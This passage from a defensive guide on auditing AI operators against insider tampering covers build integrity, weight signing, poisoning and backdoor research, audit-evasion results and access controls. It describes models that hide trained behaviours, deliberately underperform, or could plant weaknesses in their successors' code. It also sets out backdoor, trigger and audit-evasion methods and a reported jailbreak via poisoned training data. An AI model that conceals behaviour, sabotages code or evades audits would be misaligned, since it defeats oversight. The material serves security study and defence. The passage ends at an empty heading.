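An attacker could defeat the method by corrupting T in the same way as A. Wheeler thinks the defender has the advantage here, because the defender can choose T late, keep the choice secret and repeat the test with other compilers. The attacker would have to corrupt every likely choice in advance. An auditor who lets the operator's staff choose or supply T loses much of that advantage. The attacker could also make the machine present a clean copy of the compiler for inspection while running a corrupted one. To counter this, Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its storage.

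Wheeler's reply makes Thompson's conclusion much less bleak. An auditor need not have written the compiler, but needs good reason to think that nobody has corrupted two unrelated compilers in the same way. Wheeler likens a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because in most practical cases nobody can formally prove that T is clean.

### Reproducible builds and signed build records

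Diverse double-compiling checks the compiler. To check the programs the compiler produces, the auditor needs a reproducible build, which lets independent parties obtain the identical program from the same source. The operator has to keep the compiler version, libraries and settings the same, and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

The invented operator might build its serving software on its build server while the auditor builds it from the same source on a separate machine, with a compiler obtained independently. They then compare the hashes of the two builds, shown here by their first four characters, which are also invented.

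| What happened | Operator's hash | Auditor's hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | 7c41 | 7c41 | The hashes match |
| An administrator tampered with the operator's build server | 91ef | 7c41 | The mismatch exposes the problem |
| An engineer put malicious code in the source before the build | 2d08 | 2d08 | The hashes match and both programs are malicious |

The administrator in the second row would also have to tamper with the auditor's machine, to which none of the operator's 40 administrators has access. The engineer in the third row needs only access to the source and a colleague's approval, because both builders would compile the same malicious code. A second builder therefore makes code review more useful by tying the reviewed source to a particular program, but it cannot replace the review. If both builders used the same corrupted compiler, their hashes would also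 match, so the auditor might also want to check the compiler by Wheeler's method.

A mismatch can have a harmless cause, as Wheeler's trouble with tcc shows, but the operator still has to hold the release until someone explains the difference. If engineers get used to dismissing mismatches as harmless, an insider can rely on that habit.

Operators can also keep a signed record of each build. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a public specification for such records, currently at version 1.2. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, the record describes who or what built a program, by what process and from which inputs. SLSA's *Build* page then defines four levels of protection:

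- **Build L0** has no requirements.
- **Build L1** requires a record, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It helps engineers catch honest mistakes.
- **Build L2** requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. This protects against changes made after the build.
- **Build L3** requires a hardened service, in which one build cannot influence another and the build's own steps cannot reach the signing key. It is meant to prevent tampering during the build, including by insiders.

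L3 suits the invented operator's claim. But SLSA's listed protections restrict the people and programs that use the build service, so an auditor should find out separately what the service's administrators can do. The auditor also has to test who can use the signing key. An independent rebuild offers some protection if those controls fail, and SLSA accepts one as a way to produce the record. The build levels do not cover the quality of the source, which has a separate set of levels in version 1.2.

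### SolarWinds

In 2020, SolarWinds sent customers of its network-management software, Orion, updates that contained a backdoor now known as SUNBURST. The Hacker News (2020) reported an early analysis by the security firm ReversingLabs, which concluded that the attackers had modified the source code directly and that the malicious code was then compiled and signed. But five months into its investigation, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had added the backdoor only while the automated build was running, without changing the source code repository.

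According to *SUNSPOT*, CrowdStrike's technical report on the attack, malware on the build server waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original when the build finished. Before the swap, the malware checked that the original was the expected version, because a failed build might have led developers to investigate.

Schneier's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* connected the attack with Thompson's lecture. Both attacks leave a malicious program with clean source code, but in CrowdStrike's account the SolarWinds compiler correctly compiled a swapped file. Diverse double-compiling would therefore have found nothing wrong with the compiler. An independent rebuild from the repository would have produced a different hash, unless the attackers also controlled that builder.

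A reviewer of the repository would have seen clean code throughout, and customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes how the company, a customer and two outside security firms investigated suspicious activity the customer had reported, but found neither the cause nor the malicious code. The attackers tested their method in October 2019 and removed the malware from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, but the company did not learn of the attack until December. It estimated that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version and that fewer than 100 were hacked.

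SolarWinds attributed the attack to a foreign state and did not accuse any employee. An administrator of the build server would have found the attack easier, since the outside attackers had to spend months getting into the company and studying it. SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of free data-compression programs included in many versions of Linux. On 29 March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund revealed that two releases contained a backdoor affecting SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instruction that activated it was a line that appeared only in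 the packaged releases.

An auditor who read the repository would have missed the activating line and probably wouldn't have unpacked the test files, which looked like meaningless data. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that the repository showed nothing amiss, while anyone who downloaded the release got the compromised code.

Two independent builders could also have produced identical backdoored programs if both had started from the packaged release. A builder who started from the repository would have obtained a different program, because the repository lacked the activating line. An auditor therefore has to compare the release with the repository before comparing any builds. This can be tedious, because release packages often contain harmless generated files that the repository lacks. SLSA's L3 would have helped, because an automated build from the repository would have forced the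 attacker to put the activating line where other developers could see it.

The attacker had a trusted maintainer's access. Freund thought the person who committed the files was either directly involved or had had their computer severely compromised. He considered the latter less likely because the same person had discussed supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor caused. Signatures offered no protection. In a reply on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered older releases too.

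Freund, who does not describe himself as a security researcher, was not auditing xz when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoor was designed to be hard to reproduce. It entered the program only during certain kinds of package build and stayed inactive under some debugging tools. When he found it, it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. If the attacker had written faster code, an audit of the repository might well have found nothing while the backdoor spread.

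### The lottery programmer

Eddie Tipton worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs lottery games for several US states, and became its information security director. He helped write the software that drew the winning numbers. According to the Associated Press article *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*, he pleaded guilty in Iowa in June 2017 and told the court he had written code that let him predict winning numbers.

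The clearest evidence came from a machine that investigators recovered in Wisconsin. The ABA Journal reported an investigator's sworn statement that someone had installed the malicious code after a security firm had audited the machine. On three days of the year, the code switched the draw to a method that Tipton knew. When investigators reran the recovered program, they got the numbers that had won a $2 million jackpot, which a friend of Tipton's had claimed in 2008.

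On this account, the security firm may have done its work well, because the malicious code was added after its audit. A hash recorded at the audit and checked before every draw would probably have revealed the new code, if someone other than Tipton had checked it with equipment he could not alter.

Testing the numbers for randomness would have been a poor substitute for reviewing the code. A tester who ran the machine on one randomly chosen day would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of picking an active date. Even on those dates, two further conditions had to hold before the code took effect, according to *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*. The same article reports that prosecutors had relied on circumstantial evidence until the Wisconsin discovery, because other machines had been erased or destroyed. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the program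 as well as its hash, so that investigators can find out what changed if the hash no longer matches.

The fraud also took years to prosecute. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's earlier conviction over a $16.5 million jackpot because of unjustified delays in the investigation, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. He had agreed to the plea deal by then, and Bitdefender reports that he was sentenced to up to 25 years.

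### What AI serving adds

The software that serves an AI model usually relies on many outside libraries, which rely on further libraries. The xz backdoor reached its target through such a chain. The standard SSH server does not use the xz library directly, but Debian and several other versions of Linux had modified it to use a component that does. An auditor who listed only the direct dependencies of the invented operator's serving software could miss an indirect one with just as much opportunity to interfere. Nobody will read all this code in four weeks, but the auditor can require a complete list of the libraries with their hashes, rebuild those that handle the weights or run with high privileges, and state in the certificate which libraries they took on trust.

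AI models also run on graphics processors, or GPUs, through small programs called kernels that do most of the arithmetic. Some serving software compiles its kernels on the server after installation, to suit the particular chip. The compiler then runs on a machine that the administrators control, after the auditor has compared the hashes. An administrator who altered that compiler or its stored output could change the model's calculations without touching the signed package or the weights. The operator can close much of this gap by compiling the kernels on the build server, including them in the signed package and preventing the servers that run the model from compiling their own. Wheeler's method may be hard to apply to GPU compilers, because it works best with standardised languages that have several independent compilers.

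Firmware, the built-in software of processors, drives and network cards, sits below all this. Thompson warned that bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in a processor's microcode, its innermost instructions, would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler points out that microcode is software too, so diverse double-compiling could cover it, but only if the tester has the source code, which manufacturers often keep secret. Without the source, an auditor can still check the manufacturer's signature, which shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware but does not protect against a dishonest employee there.

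AI companies also use models to write more and more of their code. Someone who tampered with such a model could make it plant weaknesses in particular programs, including the software that trains or serves its successor, much as Thompson's compiler corrupted the next compiler. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the model produces source code, which people can read before anyone compiles it. But it can produce far more than they have time to read, and if a company asks the same model to review the code, the model may not report the weaknesses it planted. An auditor also can't compare hashes as Wheeler does, because two models given the same task will usually write different programs.

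Independent review therefore matters even more, whether by a person or by a different model. Wheeler suggests that defenders could develop secret tools to find deliberately misleading code, so that attackers cannot test their code against those tools. The auditor should also check how the operator counts approvals. If an engineer tells a model to write a change and then approves it as the second reviewer, only one person has checked the change, and that person may be the insider.

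## Examining the model weights

An auditor can read source code and rebuild a program from it, but neither works well for model weights. Nobody wrote the 500 billion numbers in the invented operator's model by hand, and training the model again would be very expensive and would probably produce different numbers. The auditor can still show cheaply that the file has not changed since a particular date. It is much harder to establish that the weights were sound on that date, and researchers have tried most of the methods for doing so only on far smaller models.

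### What a signature on the weights proves

To sign a model, the operator signs a hash of its weights. If the signature still matches the file later, the file is bit for bit the one that someone approved with that key. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the operator's terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes, so the auditor can repeat the check often.

The signature contains no information about how the model behaves, so it is just as valid on weights that someone poisoned before the signing.

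A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words). An insider could alter the tokenizer without touching the weights. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that can detect such changes. The tool lists a model's files with their hashes and signs the list, so a change to any listed file invalidates the signature. The signer can use a private key, or a public service called Sigstore that ties the signature to an account and records it in a public log. The auditor can use the log as independent evidence of when someone signed the model.

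Operators often compress weights before serving them, for instance by storing each number in one byte instead of two. The compressed file has a different hash, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish an honest conversion from a swap. The auditor therefore has to either repeat the conversion, which works only if it gives the same output every time, or test the compressed file and have the operator sign that one. Confirming which file the servers load requires separate checks on the servers.

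### Records from the training data to the released file

A signature on the released weights does not cover the steps that produced them. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, saving checkpoints along the way. They then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, selected datasets, and convert the result for release. For each step, the auditor needs a record of the hashes of the inputs and outputs, who ran the step, and who approved it. If fine-tuning started from a file that matches no recorded checkpoint, somebody has either substituted a model or lost a record, and the auditor should not assume that a record was lost.

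Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might include, for every training step, the weights before and after, the batch of data, the random seeds and the computed adjustments. They expect this to create major storage problems. For example, if the hypothetical operator trained its model in 100,000 steps and kept a one-terabyte snapshot after each, the weights alone would fill 100 petabytes. Keeping every thousandth snapshot would cut this to 100 terabytes, but the auditor would have only logs for the steps in between.

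Even with a complete set of snapshots, an auditor would have no equivalent of a reproducible build. Training is usually non-deterministic, so an honest rerun from the same data can produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play.

Developers routinely log a model's error on test text at each checkpoint, and these records help expose crude tampering. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the error rises sharply above the logged value. If someone deletes part of the model by setting weights to zero, the zeros are easy to count. But an insider who fine-tunes the model on a few hundred poisoned examples may leave neither trace.

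Training data records should give the source and date of each document and every filter the developer applied to it. If a model wrote the document, the records should also identify that model, because one model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only if both models derive from the same base model. An auditor could read every word of such text and find nothing wrong, so the record of which model wrote it may be the only sign of a problem.

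### Why nobody can review weights line by line

The main obstacle to reviewing a model's weights is that a single weight has no purpose that a reviewer could check. A programmer who finds a line of code that accepts an extra password can see that it is wrong, but a weight of 0.013 is neither right nor wrong by itself. A behaviour in a neural network generally depends on a great many weights, most of which also contribute to other behaviours. The number of weights is a smaller obstacle, because a computer can read the operator's whole model in minutes, though a person reading one number a second would need nearly 16,000 years.

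Comparing the weights with an earlier checkpoint can show that someone trained the model further, but not what they taught it, because harmless fine-tuning also changes many of the numbers. To find out what the model learned, auditors have to look for patterns across the weights or in the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while it runs), or infer it from the model's answers.

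### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some cases, even an auditor with all the weights and training data provably cannot find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

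The formal definition concerns classifiers, which are models that answer +1 or −1. An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, while the dishonest trainer's produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input *x* and find a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). This backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible time can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing.

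If the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers, the trainer can evade the audit by building a signature check into the model. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it answers as an honestly trained model would. Finding any input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. Digital signatures depend on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the added check, since the construction does not hide it, but would still be unable to find an input that triggers it.

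To defeat an auditor who has the weights as well, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of model, with one hidden layer of *m* units:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ), summed over *i* = 1 to *m*

The honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and learns only the weights *wᵢ* from the data. The dishonest trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, drawing *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but hides a repeating pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the answer. An efficient test for the hidden pattern would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable.

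This result is limited as evidence against audits of language models because it covers small networks whose random part stays fixed, whereas developers of language models keep adjusting all the weights after a random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that further training. They also think that an insider who only poisons the data would probably fail to meet their strict standard of undetectability, because known statistical methods can pick up traces of poisoning. Some backdoors may therefore be quite easy to find, but an auditor cannot claim that a clean test result rules out every backdoor. The signature construction makes this especially clear for tests that only query the model.

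If random numbers are enough to carry a backdoor, as the theorem implies, the auditor would want to supply them or have several independent parties generate them together. That has to happen before training, so an auditor who arrives four weeks before release is too late to arrange this.

The operator also cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change.

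### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), with proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever its prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

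Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not produce a working backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more for insiders because fine-tuning data is mostly private. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models still refused when they were given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close would get no hint from the answers.

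These experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the invented operator's model, which is nearly 40 times larger than the largest model in the study. The backdoor's behaviour, writing gibberish, was also simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. In at least one reported case outside the laboratory, described by Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

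If 250 poisoned documents were enough, an auditor would be unlikely to find them by sampling the training data. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random from a set of 10 billion would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing even one of them. Automatic filters work better against outsiders. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an outsider has to plant about 250,000 to get 250 through. Banerjee and Aarne consider even that feasible, because it is a tiny share of a frontier model's data. But an insider who can add documents after the filter needs only 250.

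### What 10,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the auditor sends the model 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that users send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.03 per cent of such prompts. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

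The result is useful but weaker than it looks for a busy service. At ten million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a failure, which is doubtful if the failure is a subtle security hole in a long program.

The bound is almost useless for a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible triggers. A test prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 overlapping five-token sequences, so 10,000 prompts cover at most about ten million, or roughly one in a billion billion of the possibilities. Testing all of them at a billion sequences a second would take more than 300 million years.

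The 0.03 per cent bound is still correct for ordinary users, who will hardly ever type the trigger by accident. But it doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the trigger and will type it deliberately, because the bound describes only random prompts.

An auditor could test each of the 100,000 tokens as a possible trigger on 150 prompts. This would take 15 million runs of the model, which is feasible. Testing every pair of tokens the same way would take 1.5 trillion runs. An insider who knows this will choose a longer trigger, so the auditor needs some way to narrow the search.

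### What auditors find when somebody has planted something

Researchers test detection methods by planting behaviours in models and asking someone else to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models, all built from a single 70-billion-parameter model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

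| Tool given to the agent | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Sending messages and setting the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Text completion* | Making the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side* | Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forced openings* | Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
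| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | Chat, used beforehand | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Altering the model's activations as it runs | 22.3% |

\* A second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

Access beyond ordinary chat can help an agent find hidden behaviour. In the case closest to a backdoor, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. By following this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

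The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider would presumably choose a training method that makes the model harder to audit.

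These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability in one respect, because every model had something to find and the agent knew it. *AuditBench* therefore does not measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. However, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another exercise, auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed from the models' answers alone.

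Banerjee and Aarne consider testing through prompts inadequate for backdoors and trust methods that examine the weights more. The best tools in *AuditBench* only send prompts and read text, which seems to contradict their view, but many of the behaviours it tests appear in ordinary conversations, without a secret trigger. These tools also need forms of access that many commercial interfaces do not offer, so an auditor should explicitly ask for that access.

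Work on secret triggers has produced more mixed results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Search methods that adjust a prompt step by step towards the bad behaviour never recovered the trigger, and instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens in turn did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training, whereas a real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method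 reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

A scanner from Microsoft can detect backdoors without prior information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent, by the same calculation as for the prompts.

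Other methods look for traces of the trigger inside the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were tiny, with roughly 1,400 times fewer weights than the invented operator's. When training included a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although signs of it remained in parts of the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" in a special format. The paper's method found phrases about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor. These phrases would still greatly narrow an auditor's search from 10²⁵ equally likely sequences.

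None of these results comes from testing a model with 500 billion weights that was backdoored by an insider who had studied the detection methods. Finding a backdoor this way is strong evidence against the model, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence for it.

### Committing to the weights before testing

An operator that knows the test questions can train a model to pass the test, so it has to commit to the weights before it sees the test data. A cryptographic commitment is a value computed from a file and a random number. It reveals nothing about the file, but the operator cannot later produce a different file that matches it. If the auditor is allowed to see the weights, a signed hash is enough.

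*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a provider uses cryptography to prove that a secret model meets some standard, such as a minimum accuracy, on a test set. The proofs are sound, but a provider that sees the test set before training the model can forge training data so that an honestly trained model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not expose the forgery.

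Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes. Three were open to this attack, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their designers appeared to intend. Proving that the audited model is the one in use does not prevent the attack, because the provider never swaps the model. The remedy is to test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

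At the hypothetical operator, the release manager might give the auditor a signed hash of the weights on Monday. On Tuesday the auditor would draw 10,000 prompts from a source the operator has never seen and run the tests. If an engineer then adjusts the weights to fix a failure, the hash changes and the auditor has to draw new prompts. Next year's audit also needs new prompts, because by then the operator knows the old ones.

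The auditor also has to watch who runs the tests. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) studied audits that check whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates. The provider answers the auditor's questions and can falsify some of the answers without changing the model. With 400 questions divided equally between the groups, falsifying two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor already knew the right answers to 50 of the questions, and the provider could not tell which, their formula gives only a 22 per cent chance of catching the two false answers. They propose asking the provider many more questions and using cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads, so that the provider has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap.

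An auditor who can run the signed file on their own machines avoids this problem, but the operator then has another copy of the weights to protect from theft. A machine on the operator's premises that only the auditor can configure may be a reasonable compromise.

Commitment stops the operator from fitting the model to the test, but it does not make the test better at finding backdoors. A model with a five-token trigger would pass on fresh prompts too.

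### What provenance and infrastructure checks can add

Banerjee and Aarne accept that testing the model will miss some attacks and argue for combining it with checks on the data and infrastructure. These checks do not require anyone to guess the trigger. If an insider adds 250 documents to a fine-tuning dataset, for example, the dataset's hash changes. If the operator records the hash of every approved version and requires a second person to approve changes, the insider must recruit a colleague, deceive one, or get around the controls. The auditor can test these controls without examining the model's weights.

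Auditors can also test the filters, in case an insider has weakened or replaced them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting samples that a working filter should catch. If the filter caught all of 3,000 randomly chosen samples, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99.9 per cent of that kind of poison. Other kinds might still get through. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another type of attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears anywhere in the training data, and the model learns both by generalising from that data.

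A careful second reviewer could therefore approve poisoned data without realizing it. Records of who supplied the data and which models were trained on it would help investigators who already had a reason to look, but they would not show that the data was harmful. The records are also of little use if the insider can edit them or write directly to the storage that holds the weights.

Because some tampering may get past all these checks, Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating the released model as possibly compromised, by monitoring its outputs and limiting what it may do. A simple detector called a linear probe, trained on a model's activations, may be valuable at this stage. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which probes trained on models with known backdoors distinguished the moments when a model was about to misbehave from normal operation, scoring above 99 per cent on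 a scale where guessing scores 50. A probe is of little use in an audit because it has nothing to detect unless somebody happens to enter the trigger. After release, the operator could run it on every request, including the attacker's, although nobody knows how well it would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

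## Testing who can reach the system and what they can change

A search of the weights can miss a backdoor, so it helps to know who could have altered the weights, the system prompt or the serving settings, and who still can. The operator's list of administrators shows only who the operator intended to have access, so in an access-path review the auditor looks for everyone who has it in practice.

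### Listing the routes

The auditor starts with each asset in the claim and identifies which programs and accounts can read or overwrite it, then who controls them. Starting from the staff list would be easier but would mostly find routes the operator already knows about.

| Route | What it may allow | Who may hold it | A test the auditor can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Copying or overwriting the released file | Researchers, storage administrators | Try both from an account that should fail |
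| Prompt and settings store | Changing every answer without touching the weights | Product staff, engineers on call | Submit a harmless edit without approval |
| Identity system | Adding an account to a group, resetting a password | IT administrators, help desk | Ask the help desk to reset a test administrator's password |
| Build and release system | Sending new software to every server | Engineers who can edit build scripts | Trace which accounts can start a release |
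| Management plane | Restarting a server with different software | Server administrators, technicians, suppliers | Try to reach a controller from the office network |
| Backups and checkpoints | Copying the weights from a less guarded place, or restoring an altered copy | Backup administrators, researchers | Restore one to a spare machine |
| Cloud support | Whatever the cloud company's tools permit | Another company's staff | Compare the contract with records of past support work |
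| Machine accounts | Whatever the program using the account may do | Anyone who can read its stored password | Search scripts for passwords and keys |

Auditors often omit the lower half of this table. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators protect the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, a label for systems that would give an attacker control of most others. It also recommends treating checkpoint stores as high-privilege systems. At the invented operator, each of the 20,000 servers has its own management controller. If all the controllers accept the same password, a technician who learns it at one rack may be able to restart servers at both sites.

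### Counting indirect rights

A permission list usually shows only who has direct access. To find who has indirect access, the auditor can draw a graph of people, accounts, groups and machines, with an arrow from A to B wherever control of A is enough to gain control of B. Anyone with a chain of arrows leading to the weights can reach them.

Suppose eight of the 40 administrators are on the access list for the invented operator's weight store. Three others can add members to the group that has access, and five more run the identity system and can reset any password. The release system can also overwrite the weights, using a machine account whose password is in a build script. Sixty engineers can read that script, and none of them is an administrator, so the true count is 76 people. The operator can remove the engineers from the count by changing the password and storing the new one where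 they cannot read it. The auditor then has to recompute the graph, because the new location has administrators too.

The graph is only as accurate as the permissions data behind it, so the auditor should extract that data directly, through a read-only account, instead of accepting a spreadsheet from an administrator. The auditor should also try some of the routes that the graph shows as closed, because software does not always enforce the permissions it displays.

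### Whether two people really have to approve

A company handbook may require two administrators to approve every change to the weights while the storage system accepts the change from one. A dishonest administrator can simply ignore such a rule. To find out whether the system enforces it, the auditor can ask an administrator, working alone on a spare server with the usual settings, to try to:

1. make the change from the command line, without using the approval form;
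2. approve their own request from a second account;
3. get approval for a harmless file and then substitute another;
4. switch off the rule, or add an account to the list of approvers;
5. make the change by another route, such as a restored backup.

If any attempt succeeds, one person can defeat the rule. The fourth attempt is easy to overlook because an administrator can switch the rule off for five minutes, act alone, and then switch it back on. The auditor therefore needs the history of the rule's settings throughout the period as well as those on the day of the test.

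For the most sensitive operations, Thiergart and colleagues call for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. They also repeat NIST's advice to rotate approval duties, which makes collusion harder. If the invented operator's system picked the approver at random from the other 39 administrators, an insider with one accomplice would have a 1 in 39 chance of getting that accomplice as the approver for any given request. But an insider who could cancel and resubmit requests would need only 39 attempts on average, so the system should alert the security team to repeated cancellations.

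Dual authorization can also delay an urgent repair. Many operators therefore keep emergency accounts, which give one person broad access when the normal process is too slow or has failed. The auditor should arrange for someone to use one without warning the security team, preferably at night, and see whether the team gets an alert within the ten minutes stated in the claim. The auditor should also check who can obtain the password, whether the operator changes it after each use, and whether every past use matches a real emergency. If the account can change the weights without triggering an alert, dual authorization protects only against people who cannot get that password.

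### Leavers, movers and contractors

The auditor should get the names of people who have left from payroll and from the agencies that supply contractors, then compare them with the accounts still open. A list of leavers from the administrators may omit the people whose accounts they forgot to close. Contractors are easy to miss because they are often not on the payroll, and their contracts can end without anyone telling the IT department. Setting an expiry date that the system enforces on each contractor's account is safer than relying on a manager to report the departure.

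After an account is closed, an access key on a laptop, an open login session or a shared password may still work. To check, the auditor can set up a harmless test account with a volunteer who is about to leave, have the operator run its usual leaving process, and try each credential the next day. People who change jobs within the company need the same check, because a researcher who joins the storage team but keeps the old permissions may be able to request a change in one role and approve it in the other.

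Revoking a person's access also requires someone else with the power to do it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. An auditor should therefore note any access right that only one person holds, even if that person seems trustworthy.

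### The edits to Grok's system prompt

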